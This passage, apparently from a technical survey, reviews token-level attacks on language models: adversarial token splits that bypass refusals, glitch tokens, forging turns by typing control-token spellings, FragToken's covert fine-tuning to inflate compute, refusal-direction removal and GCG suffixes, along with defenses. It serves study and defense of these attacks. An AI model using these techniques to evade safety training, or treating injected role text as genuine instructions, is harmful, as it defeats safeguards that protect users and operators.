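Size doesn't explain the differences, since the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model resisted much better than the 14-billion one. But Sarabamoun reports no success rate for the unedited prompts, so some of the requests counted as successes may be ones the model would have answered anyway. In Turbal and colleagues' tests, a Mistral model of the same size answered half of the harmful requests with no attack. Sarabamoun also scored most replies by looking for keywords. And because the edits change both the characters and the tokens, we can't tell from the rates how much of the effect comes from the token split.

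In Wolf and colleagues' baseline test, OLMo 2 7B gave no unsafe replies to harmful prompts in their original spelling. When they replaced eight random characters in each prompt, it gave unsafe replies to 19.5% of the prompts, about the same as for random token splits. This similarity is consistent with the model processing unusual splits as it does typos.

Providers can undo some of these edits before the tokenizer runs. Sarabamoun recommends removing invisible characters and applying Unicode normalisation, which converts variant forms of a character into one form. Normalisation turns the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting into ordinary ones, but it doesn't convert Cyrillic letters into the Latin letters they resemble, so look-alikes need a separate check. That check has to allow for people who legitimately write in two scripts. Sarabamoun doesn't test how well these measures work.

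### Why the refusal fails when the meaning survives

Geh and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the different amounts of text used in two stages of training. General training uses enough text for the model to learn a word's meaning under many of its splits. Safety training comes later and uses far less, so the model's learned refusals may not carry over from the canonical split to others.

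Scale can't be the whole explanation, because another product of later training does carry over to odd splits. Zheng and colleagues found that models with only general training recognise oddly split words but can't reply to them sensibly. These models continue a text in the same style, so they imitate the apparent typos and soon produce nonsense. They reply fluently only after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests in a conversation. This ability carries over to odd splits even though instruction tuning also uses relatively little data and only canonical splits.

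Wolf and colleagues looked for the missing refusal inside OLMo 2 7B. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One probe sorted prompts into harmful and harmless, and the other identified the topic of a harmful prompt. The researchers trained both on canonical splits and then applied them to other splits of harmful prompts:

| Split | Recognised as harmful | Topic identified correctly |
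|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Found by AdvTok | 31.7% | 58.7% |

(Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35% of the time. The random splits had as many added tokens as AdvTok's.)

AdvTok's splits hid a prompt's harmfulness much more than random splits did, but hid its topic no better. This shows that changing the split can hide more of the harmfulness without hiding more of the topic. It doesn't show that refusals are generally more fragile than understanding, because random splits damaged both signals and a search that rewards compliance will naturally pick the splits that hide harm.

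Wolf and colleagues then took 80 attacked prompts that had drawn unsafe replies and artificially restored the refusal signal while the model generated its replies. The model refused 78.7% of them, and unsafe replies fell to 5.0%. Adding a random signal of the same strength left unsafe replies at 92.5%. So the model could still refuse, but the unusual tokenization had kept the request from triggering a refusal.

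### Training on many splits

If the weakness comes from training on one split, training on many should reduce it. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on word puzzles such as counting the letters in a word. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the puzzles, using either canonical or random splits.

After fine-tuning on canonical tokenizations, the model solved 94.0% of the puzzles. Random splits at test time lowered this to 64.2%, and a search like AdvTok's, which looked for the split that most favoured a wrong answer, lowered it to 6.1%. When the fine-tuning data included random splits, accuracy under the same search was 69.6%. Accuracy on canonically tokenized puzzles stayed between 92.8% and 96.2% in every version of the training.

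StochasTok, an existing method for choosing random splits, protected well against random splits, but it protected less well against the search than did a method that chooses evenly among all splits at a given distance. StochasTok repeatedly breaks a token into two smaller ones. It can't turn "revolution" into "re" + "vol" + "ution" unless "revol" or "volution" is in the vocabulary, because it would have to produce one of them first.

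Steger and colleagues tested question answering, not refusals. Wolf and colleagues tested refusals, with a method they call consistency training. They kept a frozen copy of OLMo 2 7B, gave it prompts with canonical splits, and trained a second copy to respond in the same way to odd splits of those prompts. They then ran AdvTok afresh against each trained model, and also counted how often the model refused safe prompts:

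| Training | AdvTok success | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Consistency training, harmful and harmless prompts | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| The same with milder splits | 16.5% | – |
| The same with harmless prompts only | 31.5% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on set answers, odd splits | 2.0% | 23.5% |

Training on only harmless prompts is the best test of Geh and colleagues' explanation. It made the model process odd splits much like canonical ones, even in harmful prompts, where it removed about three quarters of the internal difference between the two. Yet AdvTok still succeeded almost as often as before. The model refused reliably only when the training included harmful prompts with odd splits, which supports the view that safety training had not covered them.

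The result gives less support to another of Geh and colleagues' suggestions, that a full solution might require building safety into general training, because 700 steps of fine-tuning removed most of the problem. But the test was fairly easy in one respect, since the harmful prompts for training and testing came from the same benchmark.

Consistency training also protected against typos that were not used in training. With eight characters replaced, at most 1.0% of replies were unsafe. It was less dependable against BEAST, one of the fluent suffix searches. The version in the table made BEAST more successful on two of the three models tested. A version that matched the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt made BEAST less successful on all three, but it lowered the two smaller models' accuracy on ordinary benchmarks more than any other version did.

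### Making the model write the odd splits

Wolf and colleagues varied the splits only in the prompts and kept the replies canonical, because they could prove that varying the replies would raise the loss. A prompt has the same right answer however it is split, so varying its split leaves the best achievable loss unchanged. A model that has to write random splits must also predict which split comes next, which raises the loss by at least the entropy of that choice. If the training data used the four splits of "cat" equally often, the extra loss would be log 4, or 1.39, each time the word appeared. The model also learns to write random splits itself. After training on heavily re-split prompts and replies, a model produced non-canonical tokens at a rate of 42%, compared with under 0.1% when only the prompts were re-split.

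*FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this side effect into an attack on the company that runs the model. A model runs once for every token it writes, so a reply in twice as many tokens takes roughly twice as much computing. In the paper's scenario, the company hires a contractor to fine-tune a model, and the contractor secretly trains it to write in smaller tokens. Users see normal text, and the company pays for the extra computing.

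Training a Llama model to use the smallest possible pieces made its replies 4.11 times as long in tokens, but its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.9% to 72.4%, which the company would probably notice. FragToken therefore splits replies less finely and builds its training data from the model's own answers, so that only the splits are new to it. The results on four open models were:

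| Model | Tokens, relative to the canonical split | Average accuracy, before and after | Maths accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 81.9% to 80.4% | 84.5% to 78.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.99 | 68.7% to 75.4% | 81.7% to 78.7% |
| Falcon3 7B | 2.09 | 83.6% to 82.1% | 88.7% to 83.9% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 2.23 | 82.3% to 81.6% | 79.9% to 74.7% |

Wang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minor. That is fair for the averages, but a drop of three to six points in mathematics could still reveal the tampering.

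On 50 ordinary requests, the altered Llama model took 2.44 times as long to reply as the original, although its visible text was 10.3% shorter. Other attacks that increase computation mostly make the model write longer replies, and they work only on requests that the attacker sends or that contain a secret trigger, whereas FragToken affects every request.

A set of five checks for strange prompts and repetitive replies flagged 18% of the altered model's exchanges and 22% of the original's, so it didn't distinguish the two. None of the checks counts tokens, however. A company could retokenize each reply and compare that token count with the number of tokens the model generated. The two counts were practically equal for the original models but differed by a factor of about two for the altered ones.

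## Glitch tokens and control tokens

An attacker who wants to split text into tokens in an unusual way usually has to submit token IDs, but two other weaknesses in a model's vocabulary can be exploited with typed text. *Glitch tokens* are entries that the model hardly saw in training and therefore handles erratically. *Control tokens* are reserved entries that mark structure, and they become a vulnerability if a user's text can produce them.

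### How an entry ends up untrained

Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from one collection of text, and train the model later on another. A username that appears 50,000 times in a forum archive in the first collection, for example, is common enough to get its own token. If the developers then leave that archive out of the model's training data, the token never appears in training.

In most models, a token's input embedding is trained only on texts that contain the token. If a token never appears in the training texts, its embedding keeps its random starting values, unless training includes weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. If each step shrinks an embedding by 0.01%, then after 100,000 steps it has about 0.005% of its original size. Either way, the embedding gives the model no useful information about the token when a user types it.

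*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer had to build "TheNitrome" before it could build the username "TheNitromeFan", and the fragment stayed in the vocabulary. The tokenizer uses the longer token wherever the full name occurs, so the model sees "TheNitrome" only in the rare text that uses it alone.

A single document can create such entries. Land and Bartolo traced several in StarCoder2, an open model for programming, to one file that repeated a long string of dummy Latin to show how long a variable name can be. Several Swiss German entries came from a list of solutions to a word game.

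### "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitrome"

In February 2023, Cooper and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that a set of tokens made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. The post is named after one of them, a Reddit username with a space in front. When a user asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, to repeat the name, it replied "Distribute". The model also insulted Watkins. Many of the tokens made its replies vary at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token and so should give the same reply every time.

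*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024; a third Li, who wrote neither BERT-Attack nor I-GCG) gives an example in which removing one space changes the model's answer. Asked about "The Nitrome", text-davinci-003 described a game studio. Without the space, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry.

Li and colleagues tested 182,517 entries from three tokenizers by asking models to repeat each entry, spell it and count its characters. They found 7,895 glitch tokens, or 4.3%. The most common failures were misspellings and random characters.

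### Finding untrained entries in the weights

Land and Bartolo search the model's weights for possible glitch tokens before they prompt it. If the model has separate input and output embeddings, they look for input embeddings close to zero.

Some models use one table for both purposes, and then the embedding of an unused token does change. At every training step, the model learns to raise the score of the correct next token and lower the scores of the others. A token that is never correct only gets pushed down, so the vectors of all such tokens drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of some entries that they know to be unused. If *u* is this average and *e* is the vector of another entry, the distance between them is

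distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| × |u|)

Suppose *u* is (−0.9, 0). An entry at (−0.7, 0.1) has a distance of 0.01 from *u*, which makes it a suspect. An entry at (0.3, 0.8) has a distance of 1.35 and is probably in normal use.

They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with several prompts that make repeating a token easy. A token counts as under-trained only if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every prompt. They checked the method on OLMo, whose training data is public. The values computed from the weights correlated closely with how often the model had seen each token, and testing only the top 2% found about nine in ten of the under-trained tokens confirmed by testing the full vocabulary.

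| Model | Where the tokenizer came from | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built on the model's own training data | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4's, extended | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4's, extended | 151,646 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | Its own | 256,000 | 3,161 |
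| Gemma 7B | Same as Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 800 |

Glitch tokens usually made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX and OLMo provide the clearest evidence that training the tokenizer and the model on different data causes glitch tokens, because the two models share a tokenizer but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the text used to build it. The training of the model matters too, since the two Gemma models share a vocabulary but their glitch token counts differ by a factor of four.

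Land and Bartolo could test likely glitch tokens on commercial models without access to the weights. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many entries from the shared GPT-4 vocabulary. GPT-4o has a new tokenizer with its own glitch tokens, some of which seem to come from Chinese advertisements. A few entries from Claude 2's tokenizer confused Claude 2.1, but none confused Claude 3.

*GlitchMiner* searches by the model's uncertainty instead of by patterns in the embeddings. It asks the model to repeat a token and computes the entropy of the prediction,

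H = −(sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log p(v))

The entropy is 0.17 if the model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, and 1.39 if it gives all four 0.25. Starting from one token, the program uses the gradient to estimate the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. On ten open models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it checked were glitch tokens, 10.5% more than with the best earlier method. However, this search could miss a token that the model confidently mistakes for another word, because its entropy is low.

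### Why a 2026 census found so many more

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models, some of them released in 2026. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of the entries failed at least one of the three tests that Li and colleagues had used. Here are five of the models, with the shares under stricter definitions:

| Model | Fails to repeat | Fails to repeat or spell | Fails any test, including counting characters |
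|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

Even the figures in the first column are far above Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1%, mostly because the tests differ. Tang and colleagues count an entry as a failure if the model doesn't reproduce it exactly in reply to one prompt. They also include entries that hold only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo left out. The model probably learned many of the failed entries but doesn't reproduce them reliably. The larger Llama model has the same vocabulary as the smaller one but fails on fewer entries, so the count partly measures general ability.

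Commercial products still have this problem. Tang and colleagues cite a bug report about GPT-6 and blog posts about GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.

### What glitch tokens give an attacker

A tokenizer can produce a glitch token from plain text, unlike an odd split, because the token is the canonical tokenization of its own text. Someone who can only type to a model, or only plant text on a web page it reads, can therefore get a glitch token into the model's input.

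Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) found glitch tokens incidentally in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*. They used GCG to make Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model do many things besides answer harmful requests, such as reveal its hidden instructions, promise a customer a refund or write thousands of tokens without stopping. The most common tokens in the strings GCG produced included brackets and other punctuation, a piece of Llama 2's turn marker, and odd words such as "Mediabestanden" (Dutch for "media files") and "oreferrer". Land and Bartolo's method later confirmed that both words were under-trained in Llama 2.

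These entries probably helped, since the search picked them out of 32,000 without being told to look for them, but they weren't necessary. In the attack that reveals hidden instructions, strings made only of non-alphabetic characters, which excludes both words, succeeded about 80% of the time. Two strings from the wider set of ordinary keyboard characters succeeded 69% and 73% of the time.

Tang and colleagues tested the effect on safety more directly by inserting glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of them. When the researchers fed in the same text with most of the glitch tokens replaced by ordinary ones, the share fell to 6.1%, so the difference comes from the tokens rather than the wording. Departing from the canonical split reduced unsafe replies here because that split contains the glitch tokens, whereas in adversarial tokenization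 it weakened refusals.

An attacker can also use glitch tokens to make a model fail at legitimate tasks. In a sample from five models, accuracy was 39.5% for copying text that contained a glitch token and 43.7% for answering a question about one. A product name that the model can't read could therefore cause a program to summarise or file a document incorrectly.

A glitch token alone doesn't let an attacker choose what the model does. "TheNitrome" made a model write about curry, but nobody chose that topic, and the same token can't be made to produce a particular web address or a transfer of money. For that, the attacker still needs a search method like GCG or an instruction in plain language. Glitch tokens also differ between vocabularies, so a new tokenizer can make an old list of them useless.

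### Repairing or removing bad entries

Bad vocabulary entries are easiest to fix before the main training run. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer on text that represents the model's training data, checking that converting each entry to text and back returns the same entry, and checking the embeddings after a small trial run.

Tang and colleagues found that deleting the merges that create glitch tokens, once a model is in use, also breaks normal tokens. In Qwen3.8, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer needs it to build "Infrastructure", which the model had handled well. Deleting such merges repaired 41% of Qwen's glitch tokens and broke 6.5% of its normal ones. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, the overall share of bad tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

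Their own method, GlitchPatch, leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces the glitch token only after tokenization. For each one, it searches in advance for other entries that spell the same text, tests the most promising combinations on the model, and stores the best in a lookup table. The table compares it with three earlier repairs, averaged over the ten models:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired |
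|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | The model's internal activity as it runs | 24.6% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding, blended with those of normal neighbours | 58.4% |
| GlitchCleaner | A small set of trained weights added to the model | 70.7% |
| GlitchPatch | The token numbers the model receives | 85.1% |

GlitchPatch uses repeating, spelling and counting tasks to choose its replacements. Its score comes from the same three kinds of task in different wording, which favours it somewhat. On tasks not used to choose the replacements (copying text, answering questions and completing code), average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier method. This kind of repair cannot fix about 5% of Qwen's glitch tokens, which are single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens can spell.

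### Control tokens and chat templates

A chatbot receives its developer's instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier replies as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how people first separated these by typing labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:". Developers later replaced the labels with control tokens, which a program inserts according to a fixed pattern called the *chat template*.

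In a typical template, a reserved token opens each turn, a label names the speaker, the text follows, and another reserved token closes the turn. The system turn, which contains the developer's instructions, comes first, followed by the user's turn. The program then opens an assistant turn, and the model writes what comes next. The server stops generating when the model produces the closing token. Other reserved tokens are placeholders for images or mark the start of a document.

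The markers also indicate how much authority each piece of text has. Developers train models to prioritize system instructions over the user's and to treat tool output, such as a web page, as information rather than instructions.

A user can type the characters that spell a reserved token. Suppose token 9002 ends a turn, and its spelling can also be encoded as three ordinary tokens, 27, 408 and 29. A user types "hello", which is token 35, followed by that spelling. If the program encodes the user's text separately with reserved tokens disabled, the model receives 35, 27, 408, 29. If the program instead inserts the text into the template and tokenizes everything together, the tokenizer can't distinguish the typed marker from the program's own, and the model receives 35, 9002. Token 9002 marks the user's turn as finished, so the user can follow it with a false system turn that appears to come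 from the developer.

Tokenizers can also produce reserved tokens by accident. StarCoder2's tokenizer lacks an entry for one of the bytes that valid text can contain, and replaces that byte with the token that marks the end of a document. Land and Bartolo also found that supposedly unused control tokens had appeared in many models' training data, probably because programming guides mention them and the tokenizer converted those mentions into the control tokens themselves.

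Attackers can also make a model write a control token. Geiping and colleagues found 16-token strings that made Llama 2 produce its end-of-text token immediately, whatever the conversation was about. Such a string could stop an agent mid-task.

### Crashing the server

*Token Injection* (Ding, Xu et al., 2025), presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference, showed that control tokens in a user's message can bring down the software that runs a model. Some reserved tokens indicate what a request contains. The servers relied on these tokens even when they came from the user's text, so a user could make a server read data that didn't exist. In several systems, one or two short text messages were enough. In the worst cases, everyone using the server lost service, potentially hundreds of people, while in others only the sender did.

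The attack exploits a fault in the ordinary program around the model. It has little to do with language and doesn't depend on how the model responds to claims or instructions. Ordinary programming can fix the fault, as Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the open-source project vLLM did. Four other open-source projects had not responded by the time of the talk, and Meta considered that users could harm only themselves.

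The abstract of the Black Hat talk *Token Injection* (2025) lists manipulation of the model's output as another possible result. But the slides report that Ding and colleagues built an automated tool to look for ways to read or alter other users' conversations, and it found none. They tested only from the outside, without examining the servers' code for such flaws.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

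Ding and colleagues compare their attack to SQL injection, a long-standing attack on databases. A website might build a database command by pasting a customer's name between two quotation marks. If the customer types a quotation mark in the name, the database treats it as the end of the name and reads the rest as a command. In both cases, a program mixes instructions with untrusted data and relies on special characters to separate them.

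The standard defense against SQL injection is to send the command and the data to the database separately. Chat software can do much the same by encoding the user's text with control-token recognition turned off, then adding the real control tokens by ID. This is safer than deleting control-token strings from the text, because a deletion can join the characters on either side into a new control-token string. It also lets programmers ask about these strings without losing part of their question.

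The widely used Hugging Face software has an option that prevents ordinary text from being converted into control tokens, but Ding and colleagues found almost no open models with it enabled. They report that the servers fail to start when the option is on, probably because the servers rely on converting the template's own markers from text into control tokens.

The comparison with databases fails once the text is encoded correctly. A database has a strict grammar, so a customer's name that arrives as data can never act as a command. A language model has no such grammar. It processes the developer's instructions and the user's text with the same network, and any of that text can influence what it does. Correct encoding therefore guarantees that the control tokens are genuine, but not that the model will follow them.

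### Believing text that sounds like a role

Ye and colleagues measured how much models rely on role markers. They put the same passages of web text inside the markers for different roles, such as user, assistant and tool output, and trained a probe to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the markers differed, the probe could learn only their effect.

They then took users' messages from real conversations and put them inside tool markers, as if the text had come from a web page. On four open models, the probe still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88% and tool output never more than 20%, so the style of the text outweighed a genuine control token.

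A plain statement that text comes from the user can have a similar effect. Ye and colleagues hid a command to send a private file to an outside server in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They wrapped the same command in 212 different framings, 24% of which stated that the text came from the user. Those that did made up all of the top 5% when ranked by how strongly the probe classified the command as the user's. In 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when that classification was weakest and 70% of the time when it was strongest.

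The link held among framings that claimed the same role. Still, a framing could shift the probe's reading and also make a command more persuasive in some other way, so the experiment doesn't prove that mistaken identity causes all of the extra successes. The experiment also used open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may separate roles better.

In 2024, Geiping and colleagues' searches also produced several strings with pieces that resembled Llama 2's turn markers but weren't the reserved tokens. However, optimising strings to have the same effect as forbidden tokens worked no better than optimising directly for the behaviour they wanted, so imitating a marker exactly doesn't seem to give an attacker an advantage.

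Adding more genuine markers may not help either. When Ye and colleagues tested long system prompts, the probe classified text less strongly as the developer's the further it was from the start, and inserting extra system markers throughout the prompt made no difference.

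## What token attacks and prompt attacks share and where they differ

"Token attack" and "prompt attack" are names for methods, while "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are names for goals. An attacker can pursue either goal by either method:

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| **Token search** | A GCG suffix after a request that the model would refuse | Optimised tokens after a planted instruction, as in the tests on Meta-SecAlign |
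| **Wording** | The "Do Anything Now" role-play | White text in a résumé that asks screening software for a good rating |

The methods overlap, since a fluent token search can end in what is effectively a prompt attack.

### Two causes of failed refusals

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, asked why jailbreaks worked on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, and proposed two causes.

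They called the first *competing objectives*. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user might ask the chatbot trained to refuse poems for a poem about rain, and add that the reply must begin with "Absolutely! Here's". The added instruction looks harmless, so the model's instruction training favours obeying it. Once the model has written those words, a refusal is unlikely, because refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text.

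The opening has to imply agreement. When Wei and colleagues replaced a longer opening of this kind with "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the forbidden answers. They also got forbidden answers by giving the model a list of rules that banned apologies and words such as "cannot". When they reversed the rules, telling the model to consider apologising, it gave no forbidden answers to any of the test prompts.

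GCG exploits the same conflict. A prompt writer asks for the agreeable opening, and GCG searches for tokens that produce it.

The second cause is *mismatched generalisation*. General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Base64, for example, encodes text as letters, digits and symbols, turning "poem" into "cG9lbQ==". GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 could follow requests in Base64, and answered some that they refused in plain English.

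Unusual splits also fit this description, since Wolf and colleagues protected OLMo 2 well only when the training on unusual splits included harmful prompts.

But many token attacks fit both causes. Adversarial tokenization splits text in ways that safety training left out, and it searches for the split that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing. A GCG suffix is also designed to make the model agree, and it looks like nothing in the safety data. The two causes are therefore more useful for suggesting new attacks than for explaining a particular one. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for these failures as "insufficiently understood".

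### Do suffixes contain hidden instructions?

Zou and colleagues found one GCG suffix with readable words that asked for the same opening as the target sequence, much like a hand-written request to begin with "Sure". Their other suffixes showed little structure, though one might expect to find such a request in them, perhaps garbled, if they worked just like the hand-written version. The strings that *Claudini*'s optimisers found also contained readable fragments, but some will appear by chance when the vocabulary is full of whole words, and people are good at seeing meaning in them.

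A better test is to write an agreeable opening into the model's reply and see whether the suffix still matters. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif did this in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, using more than a thousand GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B. Many of the suffixes still made a harmful answer more likely than a row of exclamation marks did. These suffixes must do something besides elicit the opening, even though the search optimized them only for that.

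### The refusal direction

The suffixes may work by weakening a model's refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024) tested whether this direction controls refusals in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a candidate direction at every layer and at several positions just before the reply, then kept the one that worked best on a small validation set.

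To remove the direction, they took out the part of each internal vector *x* that lies along it. If *r* is the direction scaled to length 1, the new vector is

x′ = x − (x · r) r

Suppose *r* is (0.6, 0.8) and *x* is (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, so the new vector is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6), or (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *r*. When this change was made at every layer and position, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, and Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

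Arditi and colleagues then tested how an adversarial suffix affects this signal. They ran 128 harmful requests through a small Qwen model with no suffix, with one working suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The signal was strong with no suffix and with random suffixes, but with the working suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

They traced the drop to the eight attention heads (parts of the network that move information from one position to another) that contribute most to the signal. These heads normally draw on the harmful request, but with the suffix attached they drew mostly on the suffix. This result comes from one suffix on one model with 1.8 billion parameters.

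Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They sampled 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. Nearly all the attacks then failed. When they copied the attention output at those few positions from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded. Suffixes that worked on many requests tended to dominate these positions more than suffixes that worked on few, with a correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layers.

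Attention to the added tokens can't explain every case, however, as Eddoubi and colleagues' attacks with tokens in front of the request showed.

### Searching for suffixes that weaken refusal

If a suffix works by weakening the refusal signal, an attacker could search directly for suffixes that weaken it and ignore the wording of the reply. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They kept GCG's search but replaced the token-forcing loss with the strength of the refusal signal, measured either at a single layer and position or across all layers and positions. Each search ran for 200 rounds.

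| Method | No refusal phrase | Unsafe according to Llama Guard | Harmful according to HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Signal at one layer and position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Signal at all layers and positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed inside the model | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The new method's high score in the first column is weak evidence that it works, because 39% of the replies passed that test with no attack at all. Two automatic judges, Llama Guard and HarmBench's classifier, found hardly any harmful content in the replies to prompts with the suffixes. The searches seem to have removed stock refusal phrases without getting the model to comply. Ordinary GCG did no better in such a short search, so the table doesn't show which method would do better with more time.

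*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also searched for suffixes that push a model away from refusal. The suffixes jailbroke four small models more often than the requests alone did, which succeeded 4.5% to 13.6% of the time. But the effect was much weaker than when the same method pushed models towards German.

These results, along with the low success rates when Ball, Hasrati and colleagues rewarded a larger push, suggest that the refusal direction is a real part of the mechanism but a poor target for a search. Changing the model's activity directly removes the signal everywhere, while 20 tokens of input can only influence it.

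### Do human-written jailbreaks leave the same traces?

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared the token attack GCG with a range of hand-written jailbreaks on four open models. For each type, they computed a *jailbreak vector*, the average change in the model's activity when the jailbreak is added to a request. Most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, so different jailbreaks changed the model's activity in partly the same direction.

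The team then subtracted these vectors while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously worked. On Vicuna 13B, subtracting GCG's vector stopped all 260 jailbreaks, nearly all of them hand-written. On Qwen 1.5 14B, subtracting the vector from a hand-written jailbreak that dictates the opening of the reply stopped all 240, including GCG's. Subtracting random vectors of the same size left 66% of the jailbreaks working on Vicuna 13B and 61% on Qwen.

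Stopping a jailbreak this way is weaker evidence than it looks. If every jailbreak lowers the refusal signal a little, subtracting any jailbreak's vector raises the signal again, and Arditi and colleagues' yoga example shows that a strong enough signal makes a model refuse almost anything. The reverse test, adding GCG's vector to plain harmful requests, is more convincing. It produced unsafe replies in 79% to 93% of cases on three models, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

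Different jailbreaks may have the same effect inside a model without relying on that effect alone to succeed. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that most jailbreaks weakened the model's signal for harmful content, but the size of the drop didn't predict success. A villainous role-play worked on 97% of requests to Qwen, though it weakened the signal comparatively little.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found stronger evidence of differences. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict from a model's activity whether an attempt would succeed. On methods the probes had seen in training, accuracy was at least 70% for all five models and above 80% for three. When the team left one method at a time out of training, average accuracy on that method was typically below 70% and often below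 chance.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Jailbreaks may push a model in similar directions while the features that determine whether an attempt succeeds vary by method.

The two kinds of attack also differ in degree. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' tests, GCG suffixes dominated the last positions before the reply more than 1.5 times as strongly as other added text, including a hand-written jailbreak that tells the model to begin its reply agreeably.

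### What each method requires

Here is how a typical GCG-style search compares with a typical attack through wording:

| | Token search | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually the model's weights, or at least its output probabilities | A place to type or plant text |
| Cost | Up to hundreds of thousands of model runs for one string | A person's time, or a language model and often fewer than a hundred tries |
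| Readability | Usually gibberish, unless the search rewards fluency | Ordinary language or familiar formats |
| Transfer | Unreliable, and poor from small open models to leading commercial ones | Often better, but it depends on the model the attacker started with |
| Detection | A perplexity filter catches most gibberish | A defender has to judge the content |

Some token attacks don't fit the first column. An attacker can use a known glitch token without searching for one. Splitting text into unusual tokens leaves the visible text looking normal, but it requires direct access to token IDs.

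Token search is less useful to criminals because it requires access to a model's weights, and someone with that access can instead edit the weights to delete the refusal direction permanently. Arditi and colleagues did this to a model with 70 billion parameters for less than five dollars, and the edited model needs no suffix. Token search is useful mainly if the string transfers to a model that the attacker can't edit, or if the attacker can plant it where someone else's copy of the model will process it.

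Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. Cakar and colleagues also built a version of GCG that optimises mixtures of tokens, as GBDA does, and cut the time for one suffix from 81 minutes to about two and a half. At that compute budget, its success rate on Google's Gemma 3 models fell from 58% with one billion parameters to 34% with four billion and zero with twelve billion, even though they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

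### GCG against ready-made jailbreaks in 2024

HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues, put token searches and prompt attacks through the same test. Arditi and colleagues list results for 159 harmful requests, including these:

| Model | No attack | Human-written templates | PAIR | GCG, one suffix per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 7.5% | 34.5% |
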